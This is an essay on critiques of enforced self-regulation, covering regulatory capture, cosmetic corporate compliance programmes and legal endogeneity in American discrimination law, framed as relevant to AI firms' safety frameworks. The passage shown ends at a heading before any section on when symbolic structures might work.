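# Critiques of Enforced Self-Regulation: Capture, Cosmetic Compliance and Legal Endogeneity, and What They Imply for AI Firms

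## What is enforced self-regulation, and what does it ask of the regulator?

Under enforced self-regulation, each firm writes and polices its own rules, and the state approves those rules and punishes breaches of them. Braithwaite (1982) proposed the idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* as a way to control corporate crime, and Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) built it into a wider theory of how governments should deal with business in *Responsive Regulation*. Critics have since doubted that regulators can do what the scheme requires, and have argued that firms' internal compliance programmes may exist largely for show and that firms' own ideas of compliance can become law. The same doubts are now relevant to the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves.

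### How the scheme works

Under enforced self-regulation, the government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and public interest groups may comment. The legislature sets a minimum that no company's rules may fall below. The company then appoints its own inspectors, and government inspectors spend most of their time auditing them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the company as legislator, executive and judge, because it writes the rules, watches for breaches, and punishes and corrects those it finds. A government can hand over one of these functions and keep the others. If the company fails to enforce its rules, the government enforces them with the force of law.

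Enforced self-regulation depends heavily on the firm's compliance director, who must tell the agency whenever management overrules the compliance group and commits a crime by staying silent. As long as management acts on the group's routine reports, they stay confidential so that its members can write frankly. Enforced self-regulation differs from what Ayres and Braithwaite call coregulation, in which an industry association writes one code for all its members and the government oversees it.

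Their case for the scheme starts from cost. A firm buys a service when an outsider can supply it more cheaply, and a government can likewise contract out inspection to people who know the plant. Braithwaite had studied an American drug company's Australian subsidiary. Its headquarters sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The share of firms inspected can differ just as sharply. The American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while in 1969 the federal regulator surveyed 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. These figures don't show how much misconduct the inspections stopped.

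Rules written for each firm can also fit better than uniform ones. Most countries require company accounts to be "true and fair" or something equally vague, because no detailed standard would suit both a bank and a corner shop. A company on trial can then easily find an eminent accountant to defend its books. If each company had to write and publish its own precise accounting rules, a breach would be much easier to prove. Uniform pollution limits raise a similar problem. As a limit gets stricter, more firms choose to risk the penalty rather than pay to comply, so past some point a stricter limit means more pollution. An agency that approves rules firm by firm can demand more from those that can comply cheaply.

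No complete scheme existed in 1992, but Ayres and Braithwaite found parts of one in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. American mine operators could petition to replace a federal safety standard with an alternative that protected miners at least as well. The mine safety agency granted about 600 petitions in five years, and each took roughly three person-days to investigate and approve. Violations could also lead to prison. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days for ignoring a government-approved roof plan.

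Ayres and Braithwaite admit that enforced self-regulation has weaknesses. Small firms cannot support an independent compliance group, so the state must go on inspecting them directly. Company lawyers will spend longer on the rules than any official will, and critics charge that they will write in loopholes. The book offers "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that firms also find loopholes in government rules. Readers of the early drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group. Braithwaite replied that he had seen such groups win disputes with executives in drug, coal and nursing home companies. This evidence comes from one researcher's fieldwork, and the later literature on cosmetic compliance is much less hopeful.

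### The two pyramids

Enforced self-regulation is one part of responsive regulation, the theory that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate to punishment if the firm does not cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite draw the theory as two pyramids. The enforcement pyramid ranks responses to a single firm, starting with persuasion at the base and rising through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and suspension of the firm's licence to loss of the licence at the top. The other pyramid ranks strategies for a whole industry. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base, and enforced self-regulation comes next. Above that is command regulation, in which the state writes the rules. At the lower level of command regulation, the regulator can choose whether to punish violations, and at the top it must punish them.

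A government turns to enforced self-regulation when an industry has abused voluntary self-regulation. The prospect of command regulation gives firms a reason to write decent rules, and without that threat they would have much less reason to do so.

The reasoning behind the pyramids comes from game theory. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow John Scholz's model of sulphur pollution, in which the firm either complies in good faith or evades, and the agency either enforces flexibly or insists on the letter of the rules.

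| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency insists on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the agency removes more sulphur by enforcing the rules to the letter, and the firm spends less by evading them. They therefore end up removing 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when by cooperating they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. If they expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about later rounds, they can sustain the better result through a strategy called tit for tat, in which each side cooperates at first, retaliates when the other cheats, and cooperates again when the cheating stops.

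### Capture, and a third party at the table

Repeated dealings also risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Capture grows in the same conditions as cooperation. In an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies leaned towards cooperation over prosecution when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. This pattern could reflect trust or capture. The traditional safeguard is to rotate inspectors, but rotation breaks up the relationships that tit for tat depends on.

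Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a weight, α, that a lobbied agency puts on the firm's interests, leaving 1 − α for the public's. If 25 tons of sulphur in the table above are worth $1 million, strict enforcement against a firm that evades is worth 3 − 6α to the agency and leniency is worth 2 − 3α, so the agency stops punishing evasion once α passes one third. Against a firm that complies in good faith, strictness is worth 5 − 9α and leniency 4 − 6α, which gives the same threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite call it "efficient capture" when an agency stops squeezing cooperative firms because it puts some weight on their costs. With these numbers, however, the agency also stops punishing evasion at that point, and a firm that no longer fears punishment does best to evade. With other payoffs, the agency can become lenient toward cooperative firms at a lower α than it does toward evaders. Ayres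 and Braithwaite hope that training and professional culture can widen the gap between those two thresholds by making it shameful both to hound a cooperative firm and to let a cheat go.

Their main remedy is tripartism, which gives public interest groups a legal place beside regulator and firm. The group sees everything the regulator sees, sits in on negotiations, and can sue or prosecute under the same law. In workplace safety, a trade union representative would accompany the inspector, receive the report, and bring a case if the inspector wrongly declined to. A firm that had won over the agency would still have to win over the union, and then any group that union members might set up to replace it.

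The evidence for this was thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that tripartism was not yet ready for use. Scholz had compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and Ayres and Braithwaite object that poor enforcement may produce complaints. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects further doubts from Scholz, John Mendeloff and others. The groups might turn into shadow regulators, people would dispute whom they represent, and three-way talks could end in gridlock. The necessary trust may also never form in a country as litigious as the United States.

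### Where the pyramid fails

Baldwin and Black write about responsive enforcement in general. They mention enforced self-regulation only as one level of the pyramid of strategies and do not test such a scheme. Their criticisms still apply to it, because an agency that approves a firm's rules needs a believable threat to back its approval.

Where a breach could be catastrophic, a regulator that starts with advice and then escalates may act too late, and may have to start close to its most severe sanctions. Competition and industry habits also often influence firms' conduct far more than the regulator does. If an agency already knows that a certain group of firms ignores advice, it wastes effort by offering advice first.

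The theory also works best with one regulator and one firm, each able to understand the other's signals. In Britain, a government department, local authorities and the police shared enforcement against fly-tipping, the illegal dumping of waste. A firm that hears from several bodies may not know which to take seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite had found a similar problem in Australian meatworks, where health officials wanted floors washed often and safety officials wanted them dry. They suggested letting each plant write its own floor rule. That might settle the rule, but the plant would still face two agencies that differ on when to punish.

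A sanction can be so severe that nobody believes the regulator will use it. No regulator is likely to revoke a major utility's licence, and the utility knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves made the same point about taking a television station off the air, and used it to argue for many intermediate sanctions. Baldwin and Black add that legislatures often fail to provide them. A 2006 review of British penalties found that many regulators lacked a credible severe sanction, and courts commonly set fines too low to deter.

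Another complaint, which Baldwin and Black take from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is about fairness. If punishment depends on how cooperative a firm is, a cooperative firm that has done great harm may be punished less than an uncooperative one that has done little.

### Counting fish

Baldwin and Black's alternative grew partly out of a study of enforcement they did at the request of the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). Between August and November 2005 they studied Defra's work in seven areas: fisheries, pesticides, fly-tipping, cattle identification, imported fruit and vegetables, ozone, and the ploughing of uncultivated land. They held fifty interviews with Defra policymakers, lawyers and field enforcers, then tested their draft findings with the department. The study therefore shows enforcement from the regulator's side. For fisheries they rely heavily on a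 2003 report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments.

Responsive regulators already watch whether a firm complies. Baldwin and Black name five further things that a regulator has to respond to:

- **The firm's attitudes and culture.** Quota rules could force fishermen to throw dead fish back into the sea. Fishermen found this unnatural, which gave them a motive to land the fish quietly and not declare them.
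- **The institutional environment**, meaning the laws, budgets, politics and other bodies around the regulator. European policy set the fisheries rules. Defra's inspectors shared enforcement with twelve local committees, a Royal Navy squadron and a private surveillance firm, and some of the inspections overlapped.
- **The logics of different tools.** Advice depends on goodwill, and prosecution can destroy it. When Defra prosecuted farmers under a vague law on uncultivated land, it lost the cooperation of the National Farmers Union, and its advisory work suffered.
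- **The regime's own performance**, including the harmful conduct that its rules and inspectors miss.
- **Change in any of these**, such as a new fishing technology or a new government priority.

Baldwin and Black divide enforcement into five tasks. The regulator detects bad conduct, develops rules and tools in response, enforces them, assesses whether they work, and modifies them. Because a failure at one task spreads to the others, Baldwin and Black use a grid of questions that sets each task against the things the regulator should respond to.

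Fishing boats move over a huge area and can land at many places. Inspection at sea is expensive, so Defra could afford to check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and many under-reported. The National Audit Office concluded that the number of undetected breaches was "impossible to determine".

Without that number, assessment fails too. If inspectors catch fewer offenders this year than last, fishermen may have become more honest or better at hiding. Defra cannot tell which from fish stocks, because they also rise and fall for environmental reasons. It relied instead on what it could count, such as port visits, prosecutions and the probability of an inspection. Even the records of known breaches were hard to use, because inspection districts kept them inconsistently. As a result, the department could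 not tell whether it needed new tools, or which ones. After the audit it extended satellite surveillance and the rule that larger vessels must land at designated ports, but better tools do not by themselves show how much offending still goes undetected.

A regulator who mainly audits a firm's own inspectors sees mainly what those inspectors chose to record. This is probably the most serious difficulty that Baldwin and Black's work raises for enforced self-regulation, though they do not draw the connection. Ayres and Braithwaite would retain some direct government inspection to keep the compliance group honest, and they would make it a crime to hide uncorrected breaches. Both safeguards work only if the government has some independent way of finding what the firm left out.

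### Does the theory ask too much?

An agency that followed Baldwin and Black would have to study its firms' cultures, coordinate with neighbouring agencies, estimate the offences it cannot see, and keep redesigning its methods. The Defra staff they interviewed often lacked the money for surveys, and many thought new legislation politically unrealistic. Baldwin and Black accept that the list "may appear daunting". They answer that the alternative costs more, because an agency that skips these tasks does not know whether its spending achieves anything. The 2007 working-paper version, *Really Responsive Regulation*, compares this to "shooting in the dark".

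The answer explains why the questions matter, but it does not show that an ordinary agency has the resources to answer them. Baldwin and Black report no regulator that adopted the whole framework and did better. To the worry that the framework is too eclectic because it does not specify which method a regulator should prefer, they reply that the right mix depends on the setting and that the grid helps to find it. For example, an agency that inspects the firms it already rates as risky can add some random inspections to catch dangers that its ratings miss.

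Braithwaite kept revising the pyramid. In the 2002 version that Baldwin and Black describe, the regulator still starts with negotiation but escalates according to the kind of firm. It negotiates further with well-meaning firms, deters calculating ones, and stops incompetent or irrational ones from doing harm, for instance by revoking their licences. This partly answers the complaint about firms that do not respond to threats, but the regulator now has to judge a firm's character correctly.

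In a later revision, a state that lacks the power or money to escalate can enlist non-governmental organisations and other businesses as regulators in their own right. Braithwaite calls this a "pyramid of networked escalation" on his web page, *responsive regulation*. Baldwin and Black are wary of it because some members may dominate the network, others may deadlock, and performance is harder to measure across several bodies than in one.

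## Do firms' internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct?

Under enforced self-regulation, the government relies on each firm's internal compliance structure, meaning its code of conduct, training, monitoring or complaint procedure, to find breaches that government inspectors would miss. American law already reduces the liability of firms that have such structures. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found very little evidence that they prevent misconduct and argued that many exist largely for show. In a companion article, *Organizational Misconduct*, she calls a structure cosmetic if it reduces a firm's liability without reducing its misconduct.

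### The Sentencing Guidelines

Krawiec's main example from criminal law is the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, which American federal courts have used since 1991 to sentence organisations convicted of crimes. The Guidelines' idea of rewarding compliance programmes owed much to the defence industry. In the mid-1980s a whistleblower exposed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among military contractors, and 55 of them agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, largely to keep regulators away. The contractors' representatives later testified before the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the Guidelines.

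The Commission first considered setting each fine according to the harm done and the probability of detection. It dropped this plan partly because nobody had reliable figures on detection, the same problem Defra had with its fishermen. Business groups lobbied hard for a discount for compliance programmes instead, and got it. Some people in the ethics industry called the Guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991".

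To set a fine, the judge starts from a base amount, such as the profit from the crime or the loss it caused, and multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4 that depends on the organisation's culpability score. The score starts at five, which means a fine of one to two times the base amount. An effective compliance programme takes three points off, which lowers the fine to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base amount, a cut of 60%.

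When Krawiec wrote, for a court to treat a firm's compliance programme as effective, the firm needed a written code, training or some other way of telling employees about it, monitoring and auditing, a way for employees to report violations without reprisal, and a senior person in charge. It also had to enforce the code consistently. A programme could still count as effective even if it had failed to prevent the crime. This is reasonable, because some employee of a large firm will eventually get round even a good system. But it means that the court cannot treat the crime, the most obvious sign of a bad programme, as proof that the programme was bad.

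Other parts of American law soon copied the approach. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services offered lower civil penalties to firms with effective programmes. Federal prosecutors began to consider a firm's programme when deciding whether to charge the firm, and employers could cite their programmes in defence against some harassment claims.

### Why a sham programme can pay

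According to Krawiec, the features that courts look for in a compliance programme are easy to copy. A firm can buy a code, a hotline and a training course without changing what its managers reward. A judge who sees the firm only after something has gone wrong can hardly tell whether the programme ever worked. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt these features, keep breaking the law and receive a smaller penalty when it is caught. Sometimes the whole firm profits from the violation, and sometimes the managers benefit while the shareholders bear most of the loss.

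Suppose, for illustration, that a violation earns a firm 10, the chance of detection is 30%, and the fine is 50. The expected fine is 15, so the firm does better to obey the law. Now suppose that a sham programme costs 1 and cuts the fine by 60%, to 20. The expected fine falls to 6, and the total expected cost, including the programme, is 7, which is less than the 10 the firm earns from the violation.

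A court that sometimes recognises a sham can restore deterrence. If it does so with probability q, and then imposes the full fine, the firm's expected cost is

1 + 0.3 × [20(1 − q) + 50q] = 7 + 9q.

This reaches 10 when q is one third, so the court has to recognise at least a third of the shams to deter the violation. More inspection would also work. Even if the court never recognised a sham, the violation would no longer be profitable once the chance of detection rose from 30% to 45%.

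Krawiec's second worry is that firms will waste money on programmes that may not prevent misconduct. Suppose an honest firm has a 10% chance of a fine of 50 because an employee may break the law. The same programme saves it 3 on average and costs 1. The firm has a financial reason to buy the programme even if it prevents nothing, and then to match what its competitors buy so that it doesn't look careless in court. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown*, a *Stanford Law Review* article, puts average compliance spending by multinational corporations at $3.5 million a year.

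### What the early studies found

If the programmes worked well enough, the discount might still be worth offering. Krawiec therefore went through the research on whether they do.

More than 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code. In *The Nature of the Relationship between Corporate Codes of Ethics and Behaviour* (2001), Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees, managers and ethics officers at four large Canadian companies. He concluded that codes could influence behaviour, but only "on very rare occasions". Most interviewees said the code had not changed what they did, and some had never consulted it. The interviews were long and detailed, but people may not notice a code's influence on them, or may not want to admit they needed one. The sample was also small, covering only four companies in one country.

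A code is the cheapest part of a programme, so the other parts might matter more. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kinds of measures the Guidelines recommend, and none found that these measures deterred illegal conduct. In one, M. Cash Mathews (1987) compared the codes of 485 corporations with the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies had brought against them from 1973 to 1980. Mathews found little relationship between the codes and the violations. Some kinds of code were associated with more violations, including those that required employees to sign compliance affidavits and those that mentioned the corporation's reputation. These data predate the discount that the Guidelines introduced in 1991, so they cannot show how firms behaved once it was available.

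Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002) came closer to a direct test. They followed companies over time and compared each company's programme with its violations of federal workplace safety law. They measured every element that the Guidelines recommend except appointing a specific person to run the programme. The programmes had no deterrent effect, and companies with more of these elements had more wilful and repeat violations. Managers are more likely to know about such violations, so the researchers speculated that some companies were using their programmes to hide management's part in them or to reduce the penalty.

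The correlation fits that explanation, but it also fits several others. A company that inspectors have already caught has a good reason to start a programme, and courts and agencies often require one as part of a settlement. Large companies in dangerous industries may have both more elaborate programmes and more violations. A programme may also leave written proof that managers knew the rule, which would make a violation easier to classify as wilful. The researchers could count only the violations that inspectors found, so a good programme could look harmful if it made hidden violations easier to find. An average across many companies can also conceal the difference between programmes that work and programmes that do nothing.

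Krawiec's evidence is therefore stronger against the law's confidence in these programmes than for the claim that they are useless. She wrote that most managers are probably sincere about obeying the law and may use their programmes to help them do so. She also cited research suggesting that management's example, the firm's culture and what it rewards affect misconduct. In one set of interviews, 64 retired managers from Fortune 500 companies most often blamed illegal conduct on the behaviour of top management. A court can check whether a firm has a hotline more easily than it can check how top managers behave. Later research on codes has also produced mixed results, partly because researchers have defined and measured codes differently.

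### Who fills the gaps in the law

Krawiec also uses the economics of contracts to explain how a policy with so little evidence behind it spread so far. Contracts are incomplete because the people who write them cannot foresee everything that might happen, and because courts cannot verify some of the things those people care about, such as how hard somebody worked. Each side later tries to settle the open questions to its own advantage. Krawiec argues that laws are incomplete for the same reasons. Legislators may also leave a law vague on purpose, so that a court or agency has to make the unpopular decisions.

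Executives rarely read a new statute. They learn what it requires from compliance professionals (lawyers, consultants and internal staff), who earn more when a law looks dangerous and when they supply the remedy. Executives want a remedy that disrupts the business as little as possible. A written policy and a training course suit both groups. Journals, seminars and professional associations then spread the view that the law requires these measures, which may be standard practice by the time a court rules on them. Judges have limited time and expertise, and they often measure a firm against the rest of its industry. Once they approve the measures, a firm without them looks negligent.

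In 1968, for instance, a federal court in New York raised the standard of care for people involved in selling shares to the public. Legal commentators responded with alarm and recommended many expensive precautions. When later courts were more lenient, the commentators paid much less attention. Krawiec does not suggest that such advisers are usually dishonest. People tend to believe what suits them, especially when the facts are ambiguous. Her explanation also does not require regulatory capture, since a judge with no sympathy for the industry may still approve its practices when there is no other standard to apply.

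Several legal scholars saw the same vagueness as an advantage. Jody Freeman described governing as a continuing negotiation between public and private bodies, and valued the knowledge and resources that private bodies contribute. Michael Dorf wanted courts to deliberately leave some questions open so that the people affected could work out solutions, and he cited the Sentencing Guidelines as a good example. Susan Sturm studied programmes against workplace discrimination at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, the chipmaker Intel and the retailer Home Depot. She concluded that solutions must come from inside each workplace, because outside rules will not fit its daily habits.

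Krawiec accepts much of their description of how law develops but argues that they underestimate how far firms and their advisers will exploit the gaps. She does not dispute what Sturm found at the three companies, but she doubts that it holds for companies in general. Sturm had also warned that courts might approve ineffective procedures. Krawiec concedes that her evidence concerns only internal compliance structures and that other forms of what she calls negotiated governance might do better. One of these is Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which, unlike under the Guidelines, an agency approves a firm's rules in advance. The agency can therefore reject a self-serving reading of the law before it becomes standard practice, although approving the rules does not show whether the firm follows them.

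### When firms keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when a facility's commitment to regulate itself led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

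This partly answers Krawiec, because it suggests that self-regulation can be more than cosmetic. The finding about close surveillance also fits the example above, in which better detection made the violation unprofitable even though the court could not recognise a sham. But Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement. A government that inspected less to save money would remove one of the conditions that made self-regulation work.

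Short and Toffel's other two findings raise doubts about responsive regulation, which reserves enforced self-regulation for industries that have already misbehaved and backs it with a threat. Facilities with the worst compliance records were the least likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate, and follow-through was more likely where regulators had made no explicit threat. The second finding does not prove that threats do harm, because facilities that volunteer without one may already have meant to comply. But the findings suggest that a scheme that worked for willing firms may work less well when a government imposes it on reluctant ones.

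### Thirty years of sentencing records

The Sentencing Commission tightened its criteria in 2004, the year after Krawiec's article. The new criteria defined the board's oversight duties more precisely and required firms to train their senior people and promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. The culture requirement comes closer to what seems to influence misconduct, but it is the hardest for a court to check.

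*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a review for the U.S. Sentencing Commission, reports that federal courts had sentenced 4,946 organisations since fiscal year 1992. Only 11 had received a lower culpability score for an effective programme, and 89.6% had no programme. The pattern continued in fiscal year 2025. Of the 36 organisations whose fines the courts calculated under the Guidelines that year, one had an effective programme and 35 had none, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

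Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to criminal prosecutions, but the sentencing figures cannot establish this. Of the organisations sentenced, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms may seldom have a formal programme whether or not they break the law. Testing whether programmes prevent crime would require comparing these organisations with similar ones that committed no crime, and the sentencing records do not include those.

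The figures also seem to count against Krawiec, since judges have rarely given organisations a discount for having a code of conduct. But she had already noted that only two organisations received the discount between 1994 and 2001. She explained that most convicted organisations are small, and that many were ineligible because senior managers took part in the crime. Large companies usually negotiate a civil settlement or a plea agreement, where their programmes count in their favour. If she is right, prosecutors give most of the benefit before a judge assesses the programme.

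Under the U.S. Department of Justice guidance set out in *ECCP September 2024 Redline Updates* (2024), prosecutors ask whether a compliance programme was effective at the time of the offence and whether it is effective when they decide on charges. The answer can affect the form of the settlement or prosecution, the fine and any compliance obligations that follow. Prosecutors have discretion to judge each company individually and use no "rigid formula". This may make a programme harder to fake than one that only has to satisfy a checklist, but it also makes prosecutors' decisions harder for outsiders to check. The guidance was still in use in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*.

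Many companies in an OECD study of anti-corruption programmes judged success by whether the risk of enforcement fell, according to NYU's *A Reflection on the OECD’s Report (Part I)* (2025). They told the OECD that they saw compliance as a way to avoid sanctions and damage to their reputations, and they fitted their programmes to the law that applied to them. The risk of enforcement could fall because employees were paying fewer bribes, or because the company had become better at satisfying prosecutors.

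## How can firms' own idea of compliance become the law?

Krawiec described judges who accept an industry's usual compliance measures because they have little else to go by. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, spent decades studying how this happened in American employment discrimination law. She calls the process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes from the practices of the organisations it governs.

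Edelman (2016) observes in *Working Law* that virtually all American companies have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. She explains this in six stages. Congress passes an ambiguous law, and professionals tell employers what it demands. Employers then adopt similar policies and offices, and managers recast the law's aims as business aims. Employees and lawyers come to treat the policies as compliance, and eventually judges do too. The internal grievance procedure, which lets employees complain to their employer instead of a court, went through all six stages.

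### An ambiguous law and its interpreters

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits most large employers from discriminating. But as Seron (2018) explains in a review of *Working Law*, it did not define discrimination or specify what evidence an employee needed. Courts developed two main readings, disparate impact and disparate treatment. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it shuts out more of one group than another, whatever the employer's motive. Disparate treatment requires the employee to show that the employer intended to discriminate. Over time, courts came to rely more on disparate treatment. Nobody can observe intent directly, so judges had to look for outward signs of it.

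Employers learned about the law from compliance professionals and from insurers who sold cover against employees' lawsuits. Edelman analysed their journals and related material and found they described the law as "hostile, volatile, uncertain, vague, complex". The Harvard sociologist Dobbin (2018) says more bluntly in his review, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, that these experts exaggerated the legal risk so that firms would buy their remedies. The remedies included equal-opportunity statements, written policies, compliance officers, training and grievance procedures.

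Edelman calls such a policy or office a symbolic structure if it signals attention to law, whether or not it works. The term is therefore broader than cosmetic compliance, which by definition does not reduce misconduct. A good grievance procedure is a symbolic structure too, and an outsider may not be able to tell it from a bad one.

Employers had long used grievance procedures to settle ordinary workplace disputes, and no civil rights statute explicitly required one. Some sceptics warned that a procedure for harassment complaints might make employers liable, because a complaint would make them aware of the harassment. By 1998, about 19 out of 20 large employers still had such a procedure. In Edelman's account, government bodies devised the first symbolic structures, federal contractors and colleges copied them, and other private employers followed to look as legitimate as their peers.

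### What happens to a complaint

The managers who handle complaints have to keep the organisation running and out of court. According to Edelman, they therefore tend to treat a violation of someone's rights as poor management or a quarrel between two people. She calls this the managerialisation of law. If an employee complains that a supervisor is racist, for example, the firm may arrange mediation or move the employee to another team without deciding whether the supervisor broke the law.

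The employee may prefer a quick transfer to years of litigation. But the transfer solves a problem of working relationships, and any discrimination may continue. Managers recast the law's broader aim in a similar way. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) points out that corporate talk of diversity came to cover differences in dress style as well as race.

Employees also tend to trust these structures. In experiments that Edelman reviews, participants who saw an employer's diversity statement rated the company as fair, even though they also saw figures showing that it had failed to promote women and minorities. Lawyers often tell the employees who do consult them that they are unlikely to win, particularly if the employer has a well-developed complaint procedure. As a result, some cases that might have exposed a bad procedure never reach a judge.

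### Faragher and Ellerth

Dobbin describes how the grievance procedure entered the law. Employers' lawyers kept citing it in harassment cases. Judges at first mentioned it only occasionally, then treated it as relevant in some cases, though not as a reason to clear the employer. In 1998 the Supreme Court recognised it as part of a defence in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*.

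*The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* (Ryb, 2026) explains that an employer is presumptively liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. If the harassment leads to a tangible employment action, such as dismissal or demotion, the employer has no defence. Otherwise, it can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

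The Court did not say that a written policy was enough. Boca Raton had a policy but had failed to distribute it to its beach staff, including the lifeguard Beth Faragher, and the Court held the city liable.

The second part of the defence is harder on employees. Kimberly Ellerth knew that Burlington had a policy against sexual harassment, but she never complained to other supervisors because she feared the consequences for herself, as Marshall (2005) recounts in *Idle Rights*. A court that applies the defence has to decide whether such silence was unreasonable. This fear is common and may often be justified. According to Dobbin, nearly half of the people who complain of discrimination allege retaliation. Not all of these allegations will be true, but the figure leaves out the many people who never complain.

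Some lower courts required little of the procedure itself. *How Easy is It to Win a Sexual Harassment Case at Work* (2022) recounts a case against the crystal maker Baccarat. The court recognised that the company's procedure was inadequate in some ways but ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do".

A judge also learns very little from a policy that almost every employer has. Suppose that 50 of 100 employers tolerate harassment and 95 have a grievance procedure. The procedure is most informative if all five employers without one tolerate harassment. Even then, 45 of the 95 employers with a procedure tolerate harassment, so learning that an employer has one raises the chance that it doesn't tolerate harassment from 50% to about 53%.

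The defence can still make sense because it gives employers a reason to set up a complaints procedure. But once nearly all of them have one, the law encourages them to improve it only if courts examine how well it works.

### How this differs from capture

This can happen without bribery, lobbying or bad faith. A personnel manager can sincerely believe in the grievance procedure, and a judge who sympathises with employees can accept it as evidence of fairness. Krieger and colleagues note that most federal judges have held leadership posts in organisations and represented large organisations as lawyers, and so are used to seeing formal procedures as good management. The researchers also suggest that busy judges rely on mental shortcuts, so a judge who sees a formal procedure may assume the employer is rational and fair without checking whether the procedure works.

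Because this problem differs from regulatory capture, safeguards against capture may not prevent it. Tripartism, Ayres and Braithwaite's main safeguard, relies on a union or other public interest group to notice when the firm falls short. In Edelman's account, even employees and their own lawyers often accept the firm's idea of compliance. A union that also accepted it could attend every meeting without seeing anything wrong.

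Employers also influence the law on purpose. Dobbin notes that they face the same kinds of lawsuit repeatedly, so they can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fight the ones that might set a good one. An employee with a single case has no reason to plan around precedent. Dobbin also writes of "sham" programmes and of executives who know that symbols will satisfy the courts. Such bad faith probably speeds the process up, even if it isn't necessary.

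### A test on 1,024 court opinions

In the main test of the theory, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion they asked three questions:

- Did the judge mention an organisational structure, such as a grievance procedure, an evaluation system or an antiharassment policy?
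- Did the judge treat the structure as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated?
- Did the judge defer to it, by inferring that the employer had not discriminated without explicitly examining whether the structure was adequate or effective?

So a judge who investigated a grievance procedure and found that it worked well would count under the first two questions but not the third.

Both relevance and deference increased over time, as the structures became more common among employers. The sample ends only a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so the Supreme Court's new defence cannot explain most of the increase. This supports Edelman's claim that the practice came before the doctrine. According to Seron, Edelman used opinions up to 2014 for the book and again found that judges moved from mentioning the structures to deferring to them.

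Judges deferred most when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on something nobody could observe. Deference was more likely in disparate treatment cases, which depend on the employer's intent, than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures and antiharassment policies relevant only to harassment. Judges apparently relied more on such procedures and policies when they had less direct evidence.

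Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred to a structure, even after controlling for the judge's politics. Liberal judges were otherwise more favourable to plaintiffs, but plaintiffs' chances fell further when a liberal judge deferred than when a conservative one did. Political bias therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

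These data show how judges reasoned in writing, but not whether the employers had discriminated. Some of the employers that won because of a policy may well have been innocent. A judge who has already decided that a case is weak may also cite the policy as an extra reason, in which case deference did not cause the result. And if the employee's lawyer never argued that the procedure was inadequate, the judge had little reason to examine it. The sample also leaves out disputes that ended before any judge wrote an opinion. If employers settle the cases they expect to lose, the remaining cases will favour them even without deference.

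Edelman's claim that the law approves ineffective structures needs separate evidence that they are ineffective. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to improve the position of women and minorities, and might harm some groups. Agreements that committed federal contractors to goals and timetables for hiring or promotion did bring more women and minorities into management. Because the structures vary a good deal in how well they work, a court is wrong to treat their mere presence as proof of compliance.

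### When might symbolic structures work?

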